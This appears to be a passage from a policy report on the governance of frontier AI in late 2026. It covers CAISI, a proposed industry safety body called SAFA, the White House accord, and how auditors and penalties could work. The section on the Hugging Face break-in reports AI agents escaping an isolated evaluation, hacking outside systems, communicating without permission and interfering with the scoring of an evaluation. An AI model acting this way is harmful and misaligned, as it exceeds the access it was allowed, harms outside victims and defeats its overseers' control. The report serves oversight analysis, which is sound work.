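CAISI is the obvious body to do this work in the United States, but it is in poor shape. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the old name is still in use. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. This supports the doubts some of SAFA's planners have about its resources.

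PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also reports that the office's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration spent much of June in a dispute with Anthropic, and a testing office that answers to one side of such a dispute can't easily persuade the public that its results are impartial. This is one of the better arguments for SAFA, because a second tester outside the government could contradict a politically convenient result.

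In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with CAISI. Such partnerships make a small budget go further, but they also bring conflicts of interest, such as the large stake in Scale that Meta bought in 2025. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced its own evaluation platform in July. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform will grade models on exclusive data, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the questions.

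In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But legislators have not agreed on who should test AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three main bills. One would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two would rely on independent verification organisations.

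The table compares the testers that could examine a new American model.

| Tester | How it gets the model | Access to classified knowledge | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA, as reported | Its members' agreement | None of its own | Unknown |
| CAISI | Agreement with the developer | Through other agencies | None of its own |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with the developer | Yes | None |
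| Private evaluators such as METR | Agreement with the developer | Usually none | None |

CAISI has somewhat more influence than its lack of formal power suggests. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June disclaims any authority to license models or approve them in advance, as the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out. But Hashim and colleagues say the administration's current approach amounts to approval before release. After the export controls of June, a developer has good reason to care about a government test, and it would have less to fear from a bad result at SAFA.

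### What only the government knows

Government testers can use national security information that AI companies do not have, which matters most for weapons. A tester has to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous to judge whether a model's instructions for doing so would work, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. Even a list of test questions could show an enemy where to look. Intelligence agencies also know about some of the computer systems that foreign hackers are targeting.

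SAFA could hire people with security clearances, but that would not entitle it to classified information. The government decides who may see its secrets, where and for what purpose. SAFA would therefore need the government's continuing cooperation to run classified tests, even if no official supervised the rest of its work.

The June order, number 14409, created a classified test of this kind. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens by refusing to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation", and developers take part voluntarily. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a secret benchmark for hacking ability. A model that scores above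 the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers are asked to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners.

This test covers only cyber abilities, and outsiders can't judge how good it is. The White House completed the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Government control also does not by itself separate the people who write a test from those who apply it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on AI developers for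 money, assess the evaluations.

Companies, too, sometimes have information that the government needs. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new findings about weaknesses in cryptography, the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade the standards, as Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December. Companies and the government evidently have to exchange some information that neither can publish.

Federal agencies and SAFA could sensibly divide the testing according to what each knows. The agencies could run the tests that require classified information and tell SAFA only whether a model had passed. SAFA's testers could examine deception, sabotage and attempts to escape human control, where the companies have done much of the research and few of the facts are classified. They could also repeat some of the government's unclassified tests, which would expose mistakes on either side. But if CAISI remained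 tiny and the agencies lost interest, SAFA could not do the classified testing itself, however much its members paid.

### Where to set the pass mark

To interpret test results, SAFA would need a danger threshold, the score at which a developer must add safeguards or delay a release. A separate threshold determines which models count as frontier models and need testing.

A score depends heavily on the rules of the test. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts at a set of simulated cyberattacks, and the danger threshold is 20 percent. If the test allows one attempt at each task, the model scores 5 percent and passes easily. If it allows ten and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is

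1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40 percent, assuming that the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard. The model now fails by a wide margin, although its abilities and the threshold are the same. Ten attempts are the better guide if an attacker can try repeatedly without getting caught, while a single attempt may be fairer if one failure would set off an alarm. A committee could make the test much easier by changing this one rule, and few people outside would notice.

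The companies would also know roughly how their next models perform before they voted on a threshold. If the founders' unreleased models scored 12, 15 and 18 percent, a threshold of 10 percent would put all three launches at risk, while one of 20 percent would threaten none of them. The companies could settle on 20 percent without anyone lying, because each company's experts could find reasonable technical arguments for it and no one present would have much reason to object.

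Thresholds that companies set on their own have not been reassuring. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that Meta's threshold for protective measures was too high, and that xAI had numerical thresholds but did not specify how crossing one would lead to action. It also called outside reviews of the companies' models "far from independent". But neither Meta nor xAI is a reported founder of SAFA, and a shared threshold might well be stricter than theirs.

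Mueller and Yoo's "second-best" argument draws on the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against the "nirvana fallacy" of rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. In late 2026, the federal alternative to SAFA is an unpublished framework for cyber abilities and a small testing office that no longer publishes research. A private body that tested for more kinds of danger and published its methods would be an improvement on this, even if its thresholds were somewhat too lenient.

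But the same article concedes that people with the deepest technical expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. This difference matters more for setting the threshold than for designing the test. Designing a realistic simulated attack takes specialist knowledge, and the companies have much of it. But whether a 20 percent success rate is acceptable is mostly a judgment about how much risk other people should bear, and an engineer at Google has no special authority to make that judgment.

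SAFA could have company engineers propose the tests and have people with no stake in the companies set the pass mark before anyone runs the tests on the next generation of models. It would publish the tests and the pass mark, except for details that would help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass. SAFA could do this without a government, although its founders could later change the procedure.

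### The Hugging Face break-in

Testing will miss some dangers, so SAFA would also write rules for reporting incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, the technology site Nextgov reported that a federal official had responded to the break-in by warning software vendors.

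METR published the most detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The agents ran on OpenAI's systems, so an investigator needed the company's cooperation to learn how they had behaved and reasoned.

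In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies. In November *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, quoted OpenAI's account of an episode on 19 July in which five agents had interfered with an evaluation on the company's own research computers. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered that episode, though Hugging Face could have discovered the break-in for itself.

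A SAFA rule would have been most useful for events of that second kind. It could have required OpenAI to report within, for example, three days any serious failure to contain its agents, even if no one outside the company was harmed. Google and Anthropic could then have checked their own test environments. They had reason to, since Anthropic revealed an incident that CBS News described as the fourth AI hacking incident of its kind. The rule could also have required follow-up reports, which might have led to earlier disclosure about the federal websites, depending on when OpenAI learned of the access.

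SAFA could also have required OpenAI to preserve its records and appointed an investigator, instead of letting OpenAI choose its own. METR's report shows that an outside investigation is possible without SAFA's involvement, but in a future case the company might choose a friendlier investigator or none at all.

No reporting rule would have helped with events that OpenAI had not noticed. A developer that monitors its agents poorly will find fewer incidents to report than a careful one, and may look safer. SAFA would therefore also have to set standards for monitoring, and be somewhat suspicious when a member reports few incidents.

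SAFA would also have to decide who receives incident reports. Hugging Face and the federal agencies needed to know quickly, but none of them would be SAFA members. If reports went only to SAFA, the three companies would learn about each other's failures while the victims and the public waited. State laws already require some reports to officials, so SAFA's rule would add the most by covering near misses and warning other developers.

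### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Companies have good reasons to keep incidents quiet. A candid report can embarrass the company, alarm its investors and give evidence to plaintiffs such as California, which sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. American aviation faced a similar problem in the 1970s, and a promise from the government partly solved it.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

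The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect and analyze the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report errors and near misses. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, then issue alerts and put the reports in a public database. The system has received more than two million reports.

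People report partly because doing so gives them some protection from penalties. The FAA may not use the reports as evidence in enforcement cases, except for those about accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can also avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days, even if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. This applies only if the pilot has not violated the rules in the previous five years.

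SAFA could copy the forms and the analysts but not that bargain. It could promise not to punish a member that reported promptly, and members could promise not to dismiss employees who came forward. But SAFA could not stop a state attorney general, the Justice Department or a customer from taking a member to court. A court could also order SAFA to hand over the reports it had collected, so members' lawyers might advise them to put as little as possible in writing.

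Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation, where a report about an unnamed pilot could refer to any of thousands of people. With only three companies in the system, readers would easily work out which unnamed frontier developer had lost control of several hundred agents in July. SAFA would do better to collect reports from individual employees and publish patterns across many incidents, although even the patterns might identify a company.

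Aviation also handles accidents separately from near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates crashes and can compel companies to produce evidence. Federal law bars its conclusions from civil lawsuits over damages, which lets it look for causes without deciding who should pay. By this standard, the attack on Hugging Face was an accident with an outside victim, and it needed an investigator who could demand records. The earlier warning signs inside OpenAI were closer to the near misses that pilots report to NASA.

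The law can protect incident reports made to a private organisation. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals and doctors can report medical errors to patient safety organisations, many of them private, and courts generally can't use those reports against them. An injured patient's lawyer can still obtain the hospital's ordinary medical records. Congress could protect incident reports to SAFA in the same way, while leaving the developer's original records open to investigators and courts.

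## The White House accord and the problem of outside auditors

SAFA would reportedly accredit auditors to check that companies follow safety standards and reporting rules. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, a separate scheme, also depends on outside auditors, and its six signatories have agreed to hire them by the end of the year. Neither scheme has publicly settled who is fit to audit or how much auditors must be allowed to see.

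### The accord's text

The accord's formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball's article for the privacy association IAPP. The Washington Examiner printed the full text, which is only 308 words long. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of Musk's AI business. The Next Web noted that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Both had accepted the voluntary commitments that President Biden's White House arranged in 2023. Fortune (2023) pointed out that those commitments called for third-party oversight without naming who would audit the companies. The new accord, three years later, does not name an auditor either.

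Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. First, internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and after release. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team should have the authority to check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the safeguards. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

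If each of the four layers missed 30 percent of serious problems, independently of the others, only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent, would get past all four. But if the internal team, the auditor and the directors all rely on data from the same monitoring software, anything the software misses will probably get past everyone, and the share that gets through rises to around 30 percent. The accord therefore needs an auditor who can gather evidence separately.

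People inside a company can also notice a problem and fail to persuade its executives. Duball cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing. A stronger internal team might have persuaded them, but it would still have worked for the executives who wanted testing to go faster.

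The accord lists steps that companies "should" take, but sets no penalty for those that do less. It doesn't require auditors' findings to be published, and it names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. One line allows for the steps to become law later. Open Magazine reported that the administration was considering making them law, although Duball describes Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

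Trump called the accord "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* includes the remark that it was "almost like a constitution". Safety advocates replied that a moral obligation is not enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). It can still have some force, since executives who make a promise beside the president risk embarrassment if they break it. But the public has to find out first, and a company can keep a critical audit private without breaching the accord.

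Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and author, objected that the companies had drafted the terms and would hire the auditor who judged them. Zuckerberg had addressed such criticism at the White House, telling reporters that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and that "this is a start".

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord also brought in Meta and SpaceX, neither of which is a reported founder of SAFA. Stricter terms might have attracted fewer signatures. But Zuckerberg and Musk had both reportedly resisted a regulator modeled on FINRA, and their willingness to sign suggests that they expected the accord to place little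 burden on them.

### The SI Force and its deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), the administration's AI task force, was responsible for following up the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). This started a 120-day period for answering difficult questions about how the government should handle AI. At its first official meeting, the SI Force commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. The report will evaluate risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks in biology and other fields with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models.

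Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the SI Force. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has experience supervising private auditors and private regulators. The three vice chairs include Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had warned against giving AI companies an antitrust exemption, and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

On 3 December the SI Force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates for the accord's main commitments. Semafor called the dates "official deadlines" and the accord "nonbinding" in its report of the meeting, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The commitments below come from a White House statement summarized in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

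| Date | What each company has committed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines and when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
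| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the six companies' standards must match |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |

The board meeting is the weakest of these commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

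The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they must set minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. An auditor who arrives early could point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but might then have to judge standards he or she had helped to write. The directors may also meet before any auditor has finished, and would then have to review compliance based mainly on what the company's own staff told them.

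The White House statement also changes the auditor's job. Under the accord, the auditor assesses the company's safeguards, but according to the statement, the auditor will "monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous work on the models themselves. An outsider who watches the models every day may notice more than one who visits once a year, but would also become part of the safeguards, so someone else would have to check how well the monitoring works.

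In *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, an article on a small Pakistani technology site, Faisal (2026) notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls should cover. Faisal also reports that the SI Force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum instead of separate channels for each firm. This is convenient, but it lets an industry association shape what officials hear. The Forum did not include xAI in April, so at least one signatory may have to deal with the government through an association it doesn't belong to.

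The SI Force's 120 days end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the January deadlines, so officials will have to assess the accord with few or no finished audits.

### How much oversight this amounts to

Officials have so far obtained promises, held meetings and agreed on dates. Nothing in the accord lets them approve an auditor, read the auditor's report or order a company to fix what the auditor finds. The SEC has far more power over FINRA. The administration has presented this restraint as a deliberate choice. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

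The deadlines do add some pressure. On 1 January, reporters can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have to explain itself to officials who may remember how the government used export controls in June. The six companies are also easy to compare because they share a deadline. This involves the government more than SAFA would, but it is closer to a shared timetable than to oversight, because officials can confirm that a company has hired an auditor without learning whether the auditor is doing a good job.

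### What an auditor would do

An evaluator tests what a model can do, for instance by asking it to break into a test network, while an auditor checks evidence about a company against a standard. After the Hugging Face break-in, an evaluator might have tested how well OpenAI's agents could escape from an isolated computer. An auditor would have asked whether the company had a rule for isolating its agents, whether anyone had checked that isolation before the test, who received the alarms and how long that person took to respond.

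A company needs both kinds of work, but the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". A signatory could therefore claim to have complied after hiring only hackers who never look at its management, or only accountants who read its policies but never test a model.

A paper on auditing frontier AI (Brundage 2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. According to the paper, AI is checked less rigorously than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. These levels would show readers how much an audit covered, whereas a company can now use the word "audit" for both two weeks of interviews and six months of technical work.

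A thorough method is of limited use if the auditor has a financial reason to go easy. Imagine an audit firm that charges a developer $4 million a year and expects to keep the work for four more years. A critical report raises the chance that the developer will replace the firm from 10 percent to 60 percent. Ignoring the firm's costs, its expected loss from being honest is

(0.60 − 0.10) × 4 × $4 million = $8 million

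If the firm instead writes a lenient report, it has a 2 percent chance of being exposed and losing $50 million in business. The expected loss is only $1 million, so leniency pays. The numbers are invented, but the example points to two possible remedies. If the developer can't choose its auditor or stop the payments, an honest report costs the firm nothing. If a second team repeats enough of the work to raise the chance of exposure to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to $10 million and leniency no longer pays.

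### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested both remedies on auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own.

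The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. The economists randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool regardless of the findings. Engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

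Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that some auditors reported passing numbers regardless of the true level. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit.

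Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives made the difference, since the same people behaved differently depending on who chose and paid them. The factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop that came mainly from the worst polluters.

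The experiment introduced several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or vice versa. Pollution is also much easier to check than AI safety. A second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the readings, but two competent, honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer monitors its agents well enough.

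The state mattered too, because it made the audits compulsory, set the limits and could punish factories that exceeded them. The factories probably cleaned up because they expected an honest report to have consequences. An honest report to a board committee under the accord, or to SAFA, might have no effect if the company disagreed with it.

But an industry body could copy the system without a government. SAFA's members could agree by contract to pay into a common fund, let an independent office assign their auditors, and spend part of the money on repeating some of the audit work. The hard part would be finding enough auditors, since a developer has a fair idea of whom it will get if the office draws at random from only two or three qualified firms. Developers would also object to showing their most valuable secrets to a new firm every year. SAFA could keep each auditor in place for several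 years and still prevent the developer from dismissing it early.

### What changed after Enron

American company auditing had a similar problem on a larger scale. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing it in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. Refusing to approve the accounts would have put both fees at risk. At the time, the accounting profession largely regulated itself, and the big firms reviewed each other's work.

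Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made independent directors responsible for appointing, paying and supervising the auditor of a listed company. The act also bars audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to be replaced after five years. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards and to register, inspect and discipline audit firms. The SEC supervises the board, which gets most of its money from fees on listed companies, so the audit firms can't threaten its budget.

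Congress did not go as far as the Gujarat experiment. A listed company still pays its own auditor, which its directors choose. The reform left that conflict of interest in place and added inspections and penalties. The results are mixed. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found significant deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. They pick many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits may well be lower, but certified auditors subject to public inspection can evidently still do poor work.

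The accord borrows the independent board committee from this system, but much of that committee's value comes from choosing the auditor. Under the accord, the committee receives the auditor's report but doesn't have to choose the auditor, so an executive whose product is under review could do so. The six companies could fix this quickly by changing their committees' terms of reference. The change would help less at a company such as Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

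The companies could also copy the ban on consulting. An AI developer may want to hire the same small group of specialists to design its safeguards, test them and then certify that they work. The specialists would be judging their own designs, and the design work might be worth more to them than the audit.

### Who certifies the auditors

Two commentaries from the audit industry in November asked for rules. *Schellman CEO*, an article in Fortune (Desai, 2026), welcomes the accord but complains that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to deal with conflicts of interest. Desai wants auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships before starting and submit to independent reviews of their work. Desai also wants their reports to state what the assessment left out, because a customer may take a favorable report on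 a narrow question as approval of the whole system.

Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN wrote the other commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market protects the public and shields careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with worse work.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells the accredited AI assessments that the article recommends, and A-LIGN would also benefit financially if every frontier developer needed an approved auditor. Strict rules on qualifications could keep out cheaper competitors, and perhaps research groups that understand AI models much better than accountants do but have no experience with formal accreditation. Desai does acknowledge that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the other's skills, and warns that costly assessments could exclude smaller developers.

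They may be right about the accord despite their interest. If a developer can choose any auditor, a firm that spends six months on an audit competes with one that offers a favorable report in three weeks. The Gujarat results suggest that such competition can make the reports unreliable. The same results show the limits of the two commentaries' proposals, because the auditors who reported that only 7 percent of factories broke the particulate limit already had the regulator's certification.

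SAFA's planned accreditation system faces the same difficulty. It would keep out incompetent auditors, and SAFA could reject a firm that had helped build the safeguards it would audit. But a developer that could pick any firm from SAFA's list would still tend to pick a lenient one. The reported plan does not specify how developers would choose from the list or who would pay for the audits.

The table sets these arrangements side by side.

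| | Gujarat experiment | US listed companies | White House accord | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, at random | Independent directors | The company | Unknown |
| Who pays | A central pool | The company | The company, presumably | Unknown |
| Who decides which auditors qualify | The state regulator | State licensing boards and the PCAOB | Nobody | SAFA |
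| Who checks the auditor's work | Engineers who repeat some measurements | PCAOB inspectors | Nobody | Unknown |
| Who sees the report | The state regulator | The public sees the auditor's opinion | The board committee | Unknown |

Accreditation would also give SAFA power over the auditors. If the three founders controlled SAFA, an auditor who embarrassed one of them could lose the right to work for all three, and for any customer that insisted on SAFA's approval. An audit firm with few possible clients would know this risk even if the founders never made a threat. SAFA could reduce the danger by having people without ties to the developers decide accreditation and by letting auditors appeal to an outside arbitrator.

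The government has considered doing this work itself. Under Biden, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended that federal agencies work with others on guidance for AI audits and auditors. The SI Force could act on that recommendation, and the government would be a more natural judge of auditors than a body the developers run. If the government does nothing, SAFA's list could also become the default for the accord, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are involved in both. No report so far describes such a link, and SAFA will probably not exist yet when the six companies hire their auditors in December.

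The first audits under the accord will therefore begin without an agreed qualification for auditors. Once a company has worked with an audit firm, it will have good reason to ask SAFA to accredit that firm later. SAFA may end up approving whichever auditors the companies have already chosen.

### What access means in practice

Even an honest, well-qualified auditor can judge only what the company shows. A recent example is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the non-profit METR published on 5 November. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of further AI. Public benchmarks could not have shown this, and Anthropic gave METR access to internal data.

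METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR did what an outside auditor should do by using its access to check the company's claims and publicly contradicting it on an important point of safety.

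On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing doesn't prove that METR's work led to the announcement, but it does show how much can depend on the judgment under review, because a company that decides when it has crossed a threshold also decides when the duties that come with it begin.

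But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up their work. This reason is plausible, since a description of how Anthropic uses AI to make research faster would be valuable to every competitor, and publishing it might make the race more dangerous. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing result could give the same reason, though.

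METR saw enough during the assessment to form a view, but the public received that view without much of the evidence behind it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's competence and its willingness to object if a redaction made the published report misleading. Company auditing normally requires similar trust, since investors read a short opinion and never see the working papers. But the PCAOB's inspectors can demand those papers, while nobody has the same right to inspect METR's.

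METR is also unusual in that it says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. This removes much of the financial conflict in the Gujarat system. METR still has a conflict of interest, because it can't do this kind of work unless a developer invites it in, and it might receive fewer invitations if it criticized every host. Its criticism of the August report suggests that it can resist this pressure, but newer audit firms with investors to satisfy may find that harder.

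A contract could settle some of these matters. It would give the auditor the right to see specified records and interview staff without a manager present. The company could ask for redactions only to protect security or trade secrets, and the auditor could state publicly how much the company had removed and whether the missing parts supported the conclusion. If the company refused access, the auditor would have to report the refusal. SAFA could make these terms a condition of membership.

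SAFA would be a poor place to send the unredacted report, however, because Anthropic withheld the evidence to keep it from other developers, and Google and OpenAI would help run SAFA. A separate auditing office with its own staff and strict secrecy rules might persuade the companies, but they would have to trust it with the secrets they guard most closely from each other. A government agency does not compete with Anthropic, and it is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization. Such an agency could read the full evidence, compare it with reports from other developers and tell the public whether the auditor's conclusion was sound, but nothing in the accord gives the SI Force that role.

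## Penalties, and the record of voluntary rules

An auditor's report changes little if the company can ignore it. Stan noted that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers when its plans became public in September, and no later report appears to have described any. A private body can punish its members in several ways, but none comes close to FINRA's power to put a broker out of business. Whether weaker penalties are enough depends partly on how they compare with what a company gains by breaking the rules. There is also evidence from AI companies, which have been making voluntary safety promises since 2023, and from older industries that tried to police themselves after a disaster.

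### What SAFA could do to a member

Publicity is the easiest penalty to impose. SAFA could announce that a member had released a model before finishing its tests, and the company could not escape the embarrassment by resigning from SAFA. But SAFA could not control how much the announcement hurt the company, because customers might not care about a technical violation.

SAFA could also expel a member, which would then lose its certificate, its say over the standards and its access to other members' incident reports. But expulsion would end SAFA's influence over the company just when it was behaving badly. Withdrawing one model's certificate, or suspending the company's vote for six months, would therefore be a more credible threat.

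Members could agree by contract to pay fines. A fine works best if each member deposits the money with a neutral party in advance, because SAFA then doesn't have to sue for it. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract clause that sets damages far above any plausible loss, so SAFA would probably have to tie its fines to real costs, such as repeating tests or investigating the violation. If a member disputed a fine, a court would have to settle it, so even a private penalty depends partly on the state.

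Insurers, investors and customers may have more power over a developer than SAFA does. An insurer could charge more to cover a company that failed an audit. A lender could make SAFA membership a condition of a loan, and a bank that buys AI services could reserve the right to cancel if the developer lost its certificate. Film ratings, which Sacks proposed as a model for AI, also rely largely on pressure from other businesses. No law requires a studio to have its film rated, but many American cinemas won't show an unrated one.

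This pressure depends on how much the developer needs the other party. Google can pay for its research from its profits and could cover most claims itself, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside capital. Investors may also have the wrong incentive, because an early launch that breaks SAFA's rules could raise the value of their shares.

### When a company would obey

A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

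p × F > G

where p is the chance that SAFA detects a violation, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. A government can raise F as high as the law allows. SAFA can't, because a member that faces a very large fine can leave instead of paying. The most it can impose is

F ≤ V + D

where V is what membership is worth to the company and D is any sum that the company has promised by contract to pay even if it leaves.

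Suppose a developer would gain $80 million by releasing a model before it finishes testing. SAFA membership is worth $120 million to the developer, mostly because some customers insist on its certificate. SAFA has a 40 percent chance of discovering the violation. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows change one or more of the assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative.

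| Situation | Gain from the violation | Chance of detection | Largest possible penalty | Expected penalty | Does the company obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deposit | $80 million | 40% | $120 million | $48 million | No |
| $100 million deposit | $80 million | 40% | $220 million | $88 million | Yes |
| No deposit, better audits | $80 million | 70% | $120 million | $84 million | Yes |
| Deposit and better audits, but a much more valuable launch | $500 million | 70% | $220 million | $154 million | No |

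Better audits and a larger deposit can each make up for a weak penalty, up to a point. They fail in the last row, where the company would lose only $220 million even if it were certain to be caught. SAFA would therefore deter minor violations much more easily than a rushed release of a flagship model, which may be the most dangerous violation. A company could also avoid the penalty by resigning shortly before breaking a rule, so the contract would have to keep the deposit at risk for perhaps a year after a member gave notice.

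The formula leaves out lawsuits, the anger of officials, and the bad publicity that follows a company after it resigns. It also leaves out conscience. Some executives and engineers at these companies are frightened of what they are building and would follow a good safety rule even without a penalty, though how much this affects compliance is an empirical question.

### The promises of 2023

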